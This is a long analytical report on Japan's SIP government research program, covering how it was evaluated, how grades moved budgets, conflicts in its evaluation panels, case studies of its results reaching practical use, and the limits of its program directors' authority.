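# Japan's SIP Research Program: Evaluations, Criticisms and Results

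## What is SIP, and who evaluates it?

The Cross-ministerial Strategic Innovation Promotion Program (SIP) is a Japanese government research program. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the ministries, has run it since 2014. SIP funds research that crosses the boundaries between ministries and is meant to lead to what its officials call social implementation: products on sale, public services in operation, shared databases, standards or new laws. Two phases of about five years each are complete, and a third began in April 2023.

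SIP came out of the growth policy of Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's government. It was based on two strategies that the cabinet adopted in June 2013, one for science and innovation and one for reviving the economy. That September, Abe called SIP and a sister program, ImPACT, "national priority programs", according to the Cabinet Office's *Outline and Operating Record of SIP Phase Two*. ImPACT was for high-risk research that might disrupt an industry, while SIP was for steadier advances that could be put to use quickly.

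The government also wanted to strengthen the Cabinet Office and its Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI), which the prime minister chairs. Until then, they had mainly drawn up strategy. SIP gave them their own research money, initially equal to 4 percent of the national budget for promoting science and technology. Two cases in the Cabinet Office's *Final Report of the SIP Phase One System Evaluation* (2019) illustrate the need for a stronger central body. In automated driving, rivalry kept the carmakers from working together, and no company could build digital infrastructure or change traffic rules that several ministries were responsible for. In disaster response, ministries and local governments each collected their own information, and it was unclear whether one ministry could act on another's data.

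### How one theme works

SIP divides its money among broad fields called themes (*kadai*), each containing many research topics. CSTI chooses the themes, their leaders and their budgets from the top down. In practice, CSTI's expert members make the decisions, meeting as the Governing Board to settle research plans, yearly budgets and evaluation results.

A program director leads each theme. The prime minister appoints the director with the Governing Board's consent, according to the Cabinet Office's *Overview of Cross-ministerial Strategic Innovation Promotion Program (SIP)*. Directors work part-time and come from industry or academia. Seigo Kuzumaki of Toyota, for example, led automated driving. CSTI recruits directors through an open call and excludes the theme's own researchers, so that directors can judge the work with some detachment.

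The director writes the theme's research plan, including how the results will be put to practical use, and chairs a promoting committee. The committee includes outside experts and officials from the relevant ministries, so the ministries that write the regulations can take part before the research is finished. The Cabinet Office acts as the committee's secretariat. It also sends the research funding through the responsible ministry to a management agency, which is a national research institute or funding agency. The management agency then signs contracts with the universities and companies that do the research. Because researchers answer to the director for their plans but to the agency for their contracts, it was unclear how much authority the directors actually had.

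Since fiscal 2018, an executive director, who is an adviser to the Cabinet Office, has helped the Governing Board oversee all the themes. Japan's fiscal years run from April to March.

| Phase | Fiscal years | Themes | Yearly budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2014–2018 | 11 | 32.5 billion yen; 28 billion in 2018 |
| Two | 2018–2022 | 12 | 28 billion yen |
| Three | from 2023, for about five years | 14 | 28 billion yen in 2024; 31.95 billion in 2026 |

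The first two phases overlapped. The Cabinet Office (2018) reported that a supplementary budget for fiscal 2017 provided another 32.5 billion yen for new themes. The phase-one themes still had a year to run, and one of them, on cybersecurity, had started late and continued into fiscal 2019. Themes also differ in size. In fiscal 2018 the smallest, on design and manufacturing, received 0.8 billion yen, and the largest, on surveying seabed resources, received 4 billion. The Cabinet Office says the fourteen phase-three themes were chosen in January 2023, three months before work began. Its *Additional Allocation for SIP Secretariat Operating Costs in Fiscal 2026* (2026) gives the most recent budget figure.

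### How grades moved money

SIP has two levels of internal evaluation. A theme evaluation reviews one theme's progress and results and grades the theme. A system evaluation, held midway through a phase or at its end, reviews the whole program's rules and management and makes recommendations. A panel carries out each evaluation, and the Governing Board makes the final decision.

During phase two, the theme panel scored the themes every year. In 2021 it could give each theme up to 315 points, 190 for progress toward the theme's goals and 125 for its management. The largest item, worth 50 points, was the prospect of setting up an organisation to put the results into use. The Governing Board then turned the scores into seven grades, each with a range for the following year's budget. The Cabinet Office's *Approach to Fiscal 2020 Theme Evaluation and Next-Year Budget Allocation* (2021) gives the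 scale.

| Grade | Meaning | Next year's budget |
|---|---|---|
| S | Met extremely challenging goals; results far above expectations | Up to 50% more |
| AA | Exceeded appropriate goals by a wide margin; results above expectations | Up to 30% more |
| A+ | Met appropriate goals; results above expectations | Up to 10% more |
| A | Goals and progress broadly appropriate; results as planned | No increase |
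| A- | Goals or progress insufficient; results below plan | Up to 10% less |
| B+ | Goals or progress very insufficient; results far below plan | Up to 30% less |
| B | Needs major improvement | Possible termination |

The top three grades also required good prospects of practical use.

These definitions suggest a fixed standard, but the Governing Board set the boundaries afresh each year by placing the average score at the middle of grade A. The average rose from 205 points in 2021 to about 214 in 2022, and the boundaries rose with it. A theme with 240 points would have earned an A+ in the first year and only an A in the second. The yearly grades therefore compared themes with one another more than with their plans, and a year in which every theme fell equally short would have produced a row of A's. (All twelve themes did receive an A in the final evaluation of 2023.)

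The budget adjustments were modest. In February 2020 the board raised the budget of the photonics and quantum theme by 5 percent, according to the Cabinet Office's *Approach to Fiscal 2019 Theme Evaluation in SIP Phase Two* (2020). It cut the energy-systems theme, the only one graded A-, by 10 percent. It also cut cyberspace technology and bio-agriculture, which had scored low within grade A, by 5 percent each to make their directors narrow their research topics. A year later photonics gained 10 percent and cybersecurity lost 10 percent. The Cabinet Office's *Fiscal 2022 Budget Allocation Policy Based on Theme Evaluations* (2022) shows that the range had shrunk to plus or minus 3 percent by March 2022, although every theme's starting figure was also 8 percent lower than the year before. No theme received an S, AA, B+ or B in these three years.

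In 2021 the board withheld a further 10 percent from the cybersecurity theme until the panel could check for improvement that May. It also warned every director that if a fault was left uncorrected, the theme would drop at least one grade the following year, whatever its score, according to the Cabinet Office's *Response to the Fiscal 2020 Theme Evaluation Results* (2021). After a similar check in June 2020, the board had released the money it was withholding, according to the Cabinet Office's *Response to the Fiscal 2020 Extraordinary Theme Evaluation* (2020).

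### Who the judges are

The Governing Board described the members of its theme panel as outside experts, but the panel's chair in 2021, 2022 and 2023 was Akira Sudo, SIP's own executive director. Theme directors reported to him on how they were correcting the faults that the panel had found. He also influenced their funding. In 2019 he interviewed directors who wanted extra money and reduced 30 requests, worth about 7 billion yen, to 17 worth about 3.1 billion before the theme panel voted on them, according to the Cabinet Office's *On Additional SIP Budget Allocations* (2019). Sudo therefore led the evaluation of themes he had helped to steer. Another panel member, Yozo Fujino, had ties to the program because he had directed the phase-one theme on maintaining infrastructure, though he was not evaluating his own work in phase two.

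The system panels drew members from the same group of people. Three of the nine members of the 2018–19 panel also sat on theme panels. The Cabinet Office presented this overlap as an advantage because these members could follow both discussions. In 2021, four of the eight members sat on both, including the chair, Jinichi Igarashi of ENEOS Research Institute. Yukiko Kamijo, a patent attorney and later a professor, and Yoko Yoshimoto, a policy consultant, sat on the system panels of 2019, 2021 and 2026.

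For the most recent of these, the Cabinet Office's *How the Fiscal 2025 SIP System Mid-term Evaluation Will Proceed* (2025) promised a panel separate from the Governing Board to secure objectivity, but gave seats to people involved in SIP as well as to outsiders. The eleven members included Sudo and Toshikazu Nambu. The Cabinet Office's *Minutes of the 161st Governing Board Meeting* (2026) list Nambu as SIP's executive director in February 2026. The membership list in its *SIP Phase Three System Mid-term Evaluation Report* (2026) gives only his position at Sumitomo Corporation, a trading company.

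The system panels' evidence also came mainly from participants. In 2018 about 80 people gave interviews or filled in questionnaires, including every director and management agency, officials, research leaders, and some third parties from industry and academia. For the 2021 evaluation, the Cabinet Office sent questionnaires to 327 people and received 232 replies, nearly half of them from research leaders. Interviewers also spoke to all the directors and management agencies, but to only three outside experts. The 2025–26 survey received 166 replies. Participants know the program's rules better than anyone, and they were willing to criticise them. In 2021, for example, fewer than half thought directors had been given an appropriate amount of time to plan their research. But many participants also depend on SIP's money, and their answers cannot show why other companies stayed away or whether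 ordinary ministry programs would have done more with the same funds.

### The complaints set aside in 2021

A decision by the 2021 system panel shows why its membership matters. In the Cabinet Office's *SIP Phase Two System Mid-term Evaluation Report* (2021), about 20 percent of respondents called the allocation of budgets inappropriate or somewhat inappropriate, and about 18 percent said the same of how the Governing Board worked. Most respondents were content with both, but these were among the most criticised parts of SIP's basic design. The panel pursued a third frequent complaint, about evaluation methods, but dropped these two after reviewing the written answers and interviews. Its published reason was that the two complaints were most common in themes that ranked low in the theme evaluations.

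The survey figures partly support this. In the bio-agriculture and cyberspace themes, which had both lost money in 2020, 39 percent and 35 percent of respondents were critical of the Governing Board. No respondents were critical in photonics, which had gained money. Across the eleven themes scored that February, the correlation between score and criticism is about -0.6. But the energy theme had the lowest score, and 20 percent of its respondents were critical, the same share as in the AI hospital theme, which had scored above average. In the physical-space data theme, whose score was almost exactly average, the share was 27 percent. The groups are also small, and the 39 percent in bio-agriculture is nine people.

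Even a closer match between low grades and complaints would have been a weak reason to drop the subject, because unfair grading would produce the same pattern as resentment. People whose budgets had shrunk had cause for resentment, but they had also seen first-hand how the Governing Board makes cuts, which people in well-funded themes had not. The panel was in effect using the board's grades to discount criticism of the board, while half of the panel's own members were scoring themes that same winter. Phase-one participants had already told the 2019 panel that they could not see why some themes received better grades than others. In 2026, the phase-three panel proposed ending yearly budget changes based on grades.

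### Outside checks

In phase two, evaluators also used evidence beyond the directors' own presentations. The 2019 system panel had argued that nobody could evaluate a theme properly from a short talk by its director, and it asked for visits to research sites and regular peer review by specialists from outside the theme. Management agencies arranged the peer reviews, and the Cabinet Office planned visits to all twelve themes between June and October 2021.

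The theme panel thought that both had made its judgements better informed. In the Cabinet Office's *Final Theme Evaluation Results for SIP Phase Two* (2023), the panel added that the peer reviews should have balanced the views of a technology's suppliers with those of its potential users. It also said that the summary it received for the cybersecurity theme had not properly conveyed the criticisms in the peer reviewers' report. Peer reviewers could tell the panel things that a director might leave out, but they relied on others to pass on their findings, and the panel and the Governing Board still decided the grade. Phase three added reviews by prospective users, according to the Cabinet Office's *SIP Phase Three Theme Mid-term Evaluation and Fiscal 2026 Budget Allocation* (2026).

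Ryo Hirasawa of the Institute for Future Engineering, a research institute outside the Cabinet Office, criticizes Japanese practice more generally. In *A Review of Japan's Basic Issues in STI Policy (13)* (2025), he argues that politicians approve large science and technology projects without proper deliberation, that officials manage them loosely, and that the assessment of results is a formality. He thinks Japanese evaluators attend to a project's results and neglect its risks, and that the country has neither the specialist third-party institutions nor the capable funders that should examine risk. He proposes a strict evaluation body attached to parliament and an expert assessment before any large project can go ahead.

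Hirasawa does not name SIP, and his cases are a defence research fund and a project to extract methane hydrate, a frozen gas, from the seabed. But he criticises CSTI, which he says lost its independence from the government of the day once its remit included innovation. He has in mind projects costing 3 billion yen or more in total, and even SIP's smallest phase-one theme would have passed that mark in four years at its fiscal 2018 budget. His charge of loose management does not fit SIP well, given the yearly scores and the withheld money. His point about third parties is much more applicable, because the Governing Board that chose the themes and set their budgets also made the final decision on their grades. However, his lecture slides contain no evidence about SIP itself, and they cannot show that a more independent panel would have graded its themes differently.

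## Did SIP's research reach practical use?

SIP ran for two phases without an agreed test of success. The Cabinet Office's 2019 system evaluation found that themes had different definitions of the "exit", the program's word for the point at which research goes into use. Directors and ministries sometimes defined it differently too.

Participants also disagreed about where a theme should start. SIP promised to carry work from basic research to practical use in one continuous effort. Some themes funded basic research on that basis, and the Governing Board made them drop many of those topics because it saw no business potential in them. Other participants thought the promise meant only that researchers could return to basic research when they hit a problem. The five-year limit caused similar confusion. The panel explained that the aim was to finish seven or eight years' work in five, not to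 choose work that was nearly done. Some participants replied that the deadline discouraged difficult goals.

In 2021 the phase-two system panel proposed three types of social implementation. The examples are the panel's own, from the Cabinet Office's 2021 report.

| Type | What counts | Who carries it out | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Public infrastructure and law | A public product or service starts operating, or a law is passed or amended | National or local government, national research institutes | SIP4D, a system for sharing disaster information; the land ministry's data platform |
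| II. Shared databases and standards | A shared database or simulator starts operating, or a standard is set | National research institutes, companies | A simulator for forging metal; a data platform for agriculture |
| III. Products on the market | A product or service goes on sale | One company or several | High-precision maps of motorways; a smartphone system for checking road surfaces |

The types made it clearer who had to act, but the standard they set was low. A service qualifies when it starts operating and a product when it goes on sale, however few people use or buy it. During the panel's discussions, someone had asked for a numerical definition so that researchers would know how far they had to go, but the types contain no numbers. The panel also meant the types for phase three, and in phase two each director still decided what counted as practical use.

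### The final verdicts

The 2019 panel judged phase one favourably overall, concluding that SIP had produced results no ministry could have achieved through its own research program. One example it gave was the engine combustion theme. Before SIP, Japanese carmakers had mostly paid European institutes and universities for this research. SIP brought in about 80 Japanese universities, while the carmakers contributed staff and equipment and took none of the program's money. The researchers achieved stable combustion with very lean fuel mixtures, which engineers had thought impossible, and wrote a simulation program for companies and universities to share. Each carmaker was to develop its own engines outside SIP.

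The panel considered the revival of combustion research at universities one of the theme's greatest achievements. The number of students taking part rose from 158 in fiscal 2014 to 487 in fiscal 2018. The revival would not count as a success under any of the three types. Another theme burned ammonia with coal at a working power station, which the panel called a world first, but this too was a demonstration and not yet a regular way of generating power.

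These examples support the panel's view that SIP made new kinds of cooperation possible. They are weaker evidence that ministries could not have done the same, because the panel chose them as representative successes and did not compare them with ministry programs. The panel also found a fair number of topics that concentrated on research and had no adequate route to practical use, or no organisation to take over the results. It worried that patents, samples and data would be scattered once funding stopped, and asked directors to find successors in advance.

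A separate panel reviewed the phase-one themes but gave them no final grades, because there was no budget to set for the following year. The Cabinet Office's *Final Report of the Fiscal 2018 SIP Theme Evaluation* (2019) lists their yearly grades up to fiscal 2017. A grade of B in phase one meant results as planned, the same as an A in phase two, so the table below sorts the themes by what their grades meant. The fiscal 2019 figures come from the Cabinet Office's results of February 2020.

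| Fiscal year | Themes graded | Above expectations | As planned | Below plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 2015 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2016 | 10 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 2017 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2019 | 12 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| 2022 (final) | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

The phase-one rows leave out cybersecurity because it started late. Phase one also divided the middle group into B+, B and B-, and a theme graded B- could lose up to 10 percent of its budget. In fiscal 2019, smart logistics received a B+ and fell below plan, as did energy systems. The panel had judged logistics separately from the other eleven themes because logistics recruited its researchers a year later.

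Both themes had an A by March 2023, as did photonics, which had earned the only A+ of fiscal 2019. The written comments in the Cabinet Office's final results vary far more than the grades. In photonics, the panel noted that quantum cryptography was already in practical use. In energy, a company had begun selling a new type of diode, but the panel criticised the original choice of research topics and found few links between them. The logistics theme had mainly shown how hard it was to get companies to share deliveries. For deep-sea minerals, the panel could not yet see practical use.

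Uniform A grades therefore show only that each theme did roughly what it had planned. A theme that had promised a demonstration could earn an A by delivering one, since only the grades above A required good prospects of practical use. In its own assessment of the program, the *Fiscal 2023 Administrative Project Review Sheet* (2023), the Cabinet Office nevertheless cited the absence of any grade below A as evidence that results had matched the targets.

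The sheet also lists numerical targets for five themes, and four of them hit theirs exactly:

- The big-data and AI theme aimed for 20 practical examples that raised productivity by at least 10 percent, and reported 20.
- Cybersecurity aimed to show that its technology was practical in three working supply chains, and reported three.
- Automated driving aimed for four local governments or transport operators running trial services, and reported four.
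- Photonics aimed to cut the time needed for the initial choice of a laser-processing method by 90 percent, and reported 90.

These figures mostly count trials and examples, which come before regular use. The fifth target, for the theme on data from physical devices, was that 90 percent of companies would be using internet-connected devices by 2025. Meeting it depended on the whole economy, and the Cabinet Office recorded no result. Patent applications across all themes reached 186 in fiscal 2022, more than twice the forecast of 85, but a patent application does not show that an invention is being used.

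The shared grade obscures the panel's doubts about the business prospects of four of the twelve themes. These four had the largest initial budgets in fiscal 2022, together about 10.5 billion of the 24.1 billion yen given to all twelve. The panel's doubts date from March 2023 and do not show how the four themes stood in 2026.

### Road maps for automated driving

The maps are the clearest case of a SIP result becoming a product. Self-driving cars need detailed three-dimensional road maps, and it would have been expensive for every carmaker to have its own. But map companies depended on competing to sell such data. According to Kuzumaki's *Looking Back upon SIP-adus History*, carmakers and map companies agreed on the minimum set of road features that automated driving required and treated mapping them as shared work. They left everything else open to competition.

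The firms then set up a joint company, Dynamic Map Platform, in 2017. Seventeen companies invested in it, nine of them carmakers, according to the Cabinet Office's 2019 evaluation. Commercial distribution of maps covering about 30,000 kilometres of motorway began in 2018, after large-scale tests on the Tomei Expressway. Honda used the maps in the first car on sale with Level 3 automation, in which the car drives itself under certain conditions but the driver must be ready to take over. Nissan and Toyota used them in driver-assistance systems.

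The maps therefore worked, and customers used them in cars on sale to the public. It is less clear whether they were a good business. Kuzumaki, the theme's director, gives no sales or profit figures for the company, and its owners and customers both included carmakers. It might have found fewer buyers if carmakers had not been part-owners.

SIP also deserves only part of the credit for the cars. Honda developed its own vehicle, and the government had to amend two road laws before Honda could sell it. Kuzumaki traces those amendments to a 2018 outline by the Cabinet Secretariat, a separate office that coordinated with SIP. SIP contributed by getting competitors and ministries to agree on what to share, which the industry had failed to do before.

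The theme's A rating in 2023 was for later work, which added changing traffic information to the maps and developed simulations for safety testing. The panel rated this technology among the best in the world but asked what SIP's role should be when carmakers were advancing so quickly themselves. It was also concerned about a system that tells cars when traffic lights will change, because the system needs equipment at the lights and could end up being used only in Japan.

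### SIP4D and disaster response

SIP4D, the Shared Information Platform for Disaster Management, puts information from ministries and local governments onto one electronic map. Disaster headquarters used it after the Kumamoto earthquake of 2016 and the heavy rains of 2017 and 2018. It gave police, firefighters, the Self-Defense Forces, medical teams and local governments current information on damage, road closures and shelters. The Cabinet Office's disaster-management section then made the system part of its information support team's work, with full operation due from fiscal 2019.

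The system worked in real emergencies and a government body adopted it, which is strong evidence of practical use. The phase-one disaster theme received the only A in fiscal 2017, when an A still meant results above expectations. In February 2020, the phase-two theme panel wrote that no comparable platform existed anywhere in the world.

Local governments were slower to benefit. In the final evaluation of 2023, the panel was confident that national bodies would use the theme's results but thought local governments needed much more help to install and run the systems. It said testing them one municipality at a time was too slow for disasters that happen every year, and asked the land and internal affairs ministries to organise a national rollout. As a public service, the systems do not have to make a profit, but small municipalities may struggle to pay for them or train the staff.

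SIP4D also shares the credit with the other bodies whose data it depends on and the emergency services that act on that data. The 2019 panel called the system highly effective, but its evidence was a record of where teams had used it. That record does not show how much faster teams found missing people or opened roads, or how much of the improvement came from the software.

### AI Hospital

The AI Hospital theme aimed to take routine work off doctors and nurses so they could spend more time with patients. By early 2020 its researchers had compiled a dictionary of about 370,000 medical terms, which greatly improved speech recognition in medical settings. They then built a platform for medical AI with companies, hospitals and the Japan Medical Association. The 2023 panel judged that the theme had met its goals and praised the director's management.

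The panel was much less sure that the platform could survive as a business. A technology research association, a body through which companies do joint research, was to become a company after SIP ended. The panel could not tell whether that company would succeed, and found the plan for reaching a wide range of hospitals inadequate. It also thought that wider use would require new rules on sharing patients' records and a duty to standardise data, neither of which the company could introduce itself.

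The 2020 panel had already asked how hospitals would recover their investment and how the tools would spread to regional hospitals. In fiscal 2022 the theme spent about 2.53 billion yen on research contracts. According to the Cabinet Office's review sheet, 795 million yen went to testing the system in hospitals and 87 million, about 3 percent of the total, went to work specifically on the problems of practical use. The smaller figure understates the effort, because the hospital tests were also a step towards use. But a test that SIP pays for cannot show whether a hospital would buy the system with its own money.

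SIP's contribution to the technology is also hard to isolate. The 2020 panel pointed out that many companies and public projects in Japan and abroad were developing speech recognition and image diagnosis, and asked the theme's team to show where its work was better. Three years later the panel still thought the comparison with foreign platforms was rather weak.

### Deep-sea minerals

The deep-sea theme developed ways to find and recover mud containing rare earths, metals used in electronics and motors, from a depth of 6,000 metres. The 2023 panel admired the ambition and wrote that recovery from such depths had once seemed a fantasy but was becoming real. In the same evaluation, the panel also noted that nobody had yet raised the mud from that depth in a field test, and that it was too early to judge whether the method was feasible. The second statement is the more reliable guide to what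 the theme had achieved, because it refers to a test that had not happened. The pandemic had delayed the theme, and an underwater robot built for that depth was also partly behind schedule.

Some of the survey technology was already in commercial use, but mineral recovery was a long way from it, and the panel saw no clear prospect of it becoming practical, partly because of the cost. The panel still gave the theme an A because the work had broadly followed the plan and the panel valued it for national security. Japan has few mineral resources, and the ability to recover rare earths could be useful in an emergency even if the metals cost more than imports.

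That is a reasonable argument for public funding, but it changes the test of success. An emergency capability has to work when needed, even if it cannot compete on price, and the government has to pay to keep the ships, equipment and crews available. The panel asked the government to decide soon whether it wanted a commercial industry or an emergency option. In the meantime, it suggested selling the underwater robots and other technology that might find buyers sooner. It also asked the theme to distinguish what Japan had developed from the foreign technology it had brought in. An emergency option does not fit any of the three types of social implementation well, although the 2021 panel had allowed for new types.

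### Platforms without enough users

Many phase-two themes aimed to build data platforms where organisations would share information or use common tools. In 2023 the panel concluded that these platforms generally needed more users. It recommended ways to keep new data coming in and to open the platforms to a wider range of organisations.

The big-data and AI theme built a platform for linking data across fields such as transport and agriculture. The platform was close to regular operation in 2023, and the panel thought it could support digital services throughout society. But the panel asked the theme to attract more organisations, show what they would gain from linking their data, and set up a team to study the laws that restricted access. The 2020 panel had warned that business customs, regulations and companies' habit of keeping data to themselves would be obstacles, and that the theme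 was not doing enough about them. The theme later reported 20 practical examples, but these do not resolve this concern, because a platform can produce successful examples and still have too few members to be useful.

The same difficulty appeared elsewhere in different forms:

- The food and agriculture theme built ukabis, a platform for sharing data along the food supply chain. The panel could not see how it would bring in small farms, which make up the great majority in Japan, and was unsure who would run and pay for it.
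- The theme on data from physical devices designed its tools for small companies. The panel asked for lower prices, simpler screens and the opinions of businesses that did not use them.
- The logistics platform needed the companies that send goods to join, and they remained hard to recruit.
- The materials theme had a base and money to continue its design system, but the panel still wanted more researchers to use it and worried that similar systems would spread across the country.

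These platforms shared an economic problem that better technology could not solve. A shared database is worth little to its first members, so each company has a reason to wait until others have contributed. The road-map company avoided much of this problem because carmakers agreed on what they needed and invested in it. Government bodies could adopt SIP4D as part of their duties. Most of the other platforms needed many organisations to change how they worked.

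The panels had seen the risk in time to act on it. In 2020 they told the theme teams to recruit people with experience in management, law and sales, and by the fourth year every theme had someone responsible for practical use, though that person could not oblige outside companies to join. WAGRI, an agricultural data platform from phase one that the 2021 panel used as an example of type II, had gone further and was in commercial operation by February 2020.

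### After the funding ended

Five years is often too short to tell whether research will be used, so the 2019 panel asked for a follow-up survey of phase one. SIP's rules already allowed for one if needed, in principle three years after a phase ends. The Cabinet Office reported in March 2022 that it had first run a trial on three themes. Staff interviewed the directors, sent questionnaires to the leaders of the main research topics, and then interviewed both groups about progress and management.

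A full follow-up covered all eleven themes in fiscal 2022. According to the Cabinet Office's presentation of March 2023, it aimed to assess how far each theme's results had come into use, what their prospects were and how to improve them. Jinichi Igarashi, who had also led the 2021 system evaluation, chaired the panel. Its recommendations on SIP's rules were ready by December 2022, in time for the design of phase three. Like the system evaluations, the follow-up drew on interviews with directors and research leaders.

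No equivalent follow-up of phase two could be found, though one may exist. On the usual three-year schedule, it would have been due from about March 2026. The 2023 panel had asked the Cabinet Office to hold regular meetings for each theme and to use other programs where the results needed more help. Photonic-crystal lasers, which the phase-two photonics theme had brought from university research close to a product, received such help after phase two ended. The Cabinet Office's *BRIDGE Final Evaluation of Projects Ended in Fiscal 2024* (2025) covers a project to spread their use with public money from BRIDGE, a separate program of the office.

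## Could program directors overcome scattered research and divided ministries?

Before SIP, several ministries often paid for similar research separately. SIP made each program director responsible for combining such work into one theme with one result, and for bringing in the ministries whose rules or budgets stood in the way. These tasks depended on each other because directors needed a single result to offer the ministries, and even a good result was hard to put to use without the ministries' cooperation.

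### Too many topics

Some phase-one themes ran more than 50 research topics at once. The 2019 system panel found that many topics had started from a technology the researchers already had, with no clear need for it. One theme had so many teams that researchers did not know what the others were doing until the director more or less forced them to attend regular meetings.

Many of these topics ended after poor theme evaluations. SIP had already paid for the early work, and the panel wanted the Cabinet Office and the directors to consider publishing the results of abandoned topics so that the money would not be entirely wasted. The panel had also heard that deep budget cuts had forced some teams to let good young researchers go. But the Governing Board never cancelled a whole theme, however severe the criticism, and the panel found no clear procedure for doing so.

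The panel recommended that directors spend the first year on patent searches, surveys of users' needs and feasibility studies before choosing their topics. This advice came too late for phase two. According to the OECD case study *The Cross-ministerial Strategic Innovation Promotion Program (SIP)* (2020), phase two had started earlier than planned because industry wanted to avoid a gap.

On 28 February 2019, the board adopted both the panel's report and the first theme evaluation of phase two. The Cabinet Office's *Fiscal 2018 Theme Evaluation Results for SIP Phase Two* (2019) describes much the same problem. The theme panel wrote that a theme should first set a common goal, numerical if possible, and then decide which research it needed. Without such a goal, topics did little to support one another, researchers started from available technology instead of need, and the route to practical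 use was unclear.

The panel thought the theme on data from physical devices looked like a collection of components, in which making sensors had become an end in itself. The materials theme covered metals, resins and ceramics side by side, and the panel could not rule out overlap with research at the industry and education ministries. In bio-agriculture, the panel complained of *baramaki*, or scattering money around, and said the theme showed almost no learning from phase one. The panel had the same concern, though milder, about the disaster theme.

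The grades that February covered the whole scale, from an S for AI Hospital to a B for energy. The directors had been in office for less than a year, so the panel was mainly judging their plans. Its criticism therefore shows what the themes looked like before the directors had had much time to change them.

### The year-three stage gate

The 2019 system panel had suggested a stage gate after about three years to decide whether to extend each theme. Phase two instead adopted a gate for research topics. In fiscal 2020, each director reviewed every topic in their theme and could not continue any that had no prospect of an organisation using its results. The theme panel then checked how well the directors had done this, according to the Cabinet Office's *Fiscal 2020 Theme Evaluation Results for SIP Phase Two* (2021). All twelve themes continued into the fourth year.

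The panel praised the many directors who had shortened their lists of topics, but did not report how many topics they removed or how much money this freed. The cyberspace theme, for example, concentrated on human-computer interaction and on linking data from different fields, two of its main lines of work. Bio-agriculture dropped some projects. In logistics, the director narrowed the research and reorganised the teams, after which the panel could see how the parts worked together.

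Directors were reasonable people to run the review because they knew their topics well and did none of the research. But they had also written the plans that contained those topics. The panel said the automated driving theme still needed to narrow down what it would do before SIP ended. In 2019, it had questioned why SIP was running trials in rural areas when local bodies could organise them. Two years later the trials were still part of the theme, and the panel asked that it keep only the parts needed for practical use.

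Some directors brought scattered work together. By 2021 the theme on physical devices had organised its teams around a single platform that would help small companies use internet-connected equipment. In the final evaluation of 2023, the panel said the director had combined systems and sensors that at first seemed unrelated. It also credited the photonics director with building links between laser processing, quantum cryptography and quantum computing. The cyberspace theme was less successful. The panel wrote that its topics were well placed to help one another but in some respects had not done so.

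### The energy theme

The energy theme, which received the lowest possible grade, a B, in February 2019, shows how far a director could repair a bad start. Its four parts were an overall design for an energy system in a society without carbon emissions, wireless power transmission, new ways of using carbon resources, and a general-purpose power module (a semiconductor unit that controls electric current).

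The panel thought the three technologies had been chosen first and then merely bundled into a theme, when the research should have followed from an overall design. Other ministries were already funding work on greenhouse gases, and the panel could not see why these projects belonged in SIP. It objected to continuing them as they stood.

The individual projects also had problems. Wireless power would require rule changes, but the theme had no plan for them. The panel considered it essential to involve the internal affairs ministry, which is responsible for the Radio Act, and the land ministry, which manages roads. The panel also could not tell who needed the power module, whereas a phase-one theme on power electronics had involved user companies from the start.

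By February 2021 the theme had three parts: system design, semiconductor devices and wireless power. The evaluation no longer mentioned separate work on carbon resources. The panel saw the parts starting to work together and gave the theme an A.

Two years later the panel was less satisfied. Topics that did not fit had been removed early in the phase, but none had been added that the overall design might have needed. The links between topics were limited for a theme originally meant to help design the country's energy system. The panel concluded that the director, Takao Kashiwagi of the Tokyo Institute of Technology, could not solve this problem alone, because it came from how topics had been chosen when the theme was designed, and that the government should have dealt with it then.

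A Cabinet Office notice of 13 April 2018 supports this account. It already listed carbon recycling and efficient wireless power transmission among the contents of the energy theme, although the Governing Board had approved Kashiwagi's selection only the day before and he had not yet been formally appointed. The office said the contents might change once the directors wrote their research plans, so he had some room to start again, but the theme kept much of its original list.

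The case also shows that a stage-gate review can make a theme smaller and more consistent by stopping weak topics, but it cannot add research that was missing from the start.

### Recruiting the phase-two directors

The government chose the directors in a hurry. The Governing Board settled on twelve candidate themes on 8 March 2018, and the call for directors ran from 9 to 23 March. Fifteen people applied for the twelve posts. After reading their applications and interviewing them, the board approved eleven on 12 April. It found nobody suitable for photonics and advertised that post again.

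There was little competition for the posts. Only four applicants were unsuccessful, so unless people applied for more than one theme, at least seven of the eleven successful candidates had no rival. Still, those chosen included senior figures from Toyota, Kirin and Fujitsu's research company, and the 2019 system panel thought phase one had shown there were enough capable people for the job. But the board had few alternatives, and other executives and professors had only two weeks to consider a five-year commitment.

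Four of the eleven program directors had also directed themes in phase one. This experience helped in automated driving, where the 2019 theme panel praised Seigo Kuzumaki for applying what he had learned about management. But the same panel told Teruo Kishi, who had led the structural materials theme in phase one, that the lessons of that phase had not been applied in his new materials theme. The 2023 panel accepted an earlier judgement that the government had not prepared phase two thoroughly enough.

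### Strong over researchers, weak over ministries

The 2019 system panel said the program directors had much more power than the heads of other government research programs, so it was important for the board to evaluate them every year. But the panel also said that the directors' role was unclear and that some had mainly reconciled the interests of the people involved.

SIP took the idea of a program director partly from DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. According to the panel, a DARPA leader can decide everything from the top down but must resign if the work fails. SIP's directors had less authority and less responsibility.

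The two descriptions are consistent because the directors had much more power over researchers than over anyone else. They could write the research plan, divide the budget and, as the OECD notes, fund work without an open call if they had a good reason. Many told the system panel that outside reviewers' criticisms had helped them persuade researchers to accept cuts.

In the 2021 system panel's survey, 49 percent of respondents called the directors' authority appropriate and another 37 percent called it rather appropriate, a total of 86 percent. Fewer than 6 percent found it inappropriate. This is good evidence that the arrangement was acceptable to the people who worked under it. It is weaker evidence that the directors had enough power, for two reasons:

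- Only 11 of the respondents were directors, while about a quarter were ministry officials. The published figures do not separate the directors' answers from the rest.
- The question was whether the authority was appropriate. An official who would not want an outsider giving orders to a ministry could sincerely say yes.

The survey also came two years after the DARPA comparison and concerned a different phase. Some conditions had improved by then. For example, the Cabinet Office had allowed management agencies to employ the directors' deputies.

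Directors faced considerable practical limits. SIP made the post part-time because of doubts that enough people had the energy and detachment for a full-time job, but many directors worked almost full-time anyway. The OECD reports that the director of automated driving had to attend more than 200 meetings in five years. He had five full-time staff at the Cabinet Office and ten at the management agency, but several other directors told the OECD or the government that their administrative support was inadequate. Civil-service rules also held down directors' pay.

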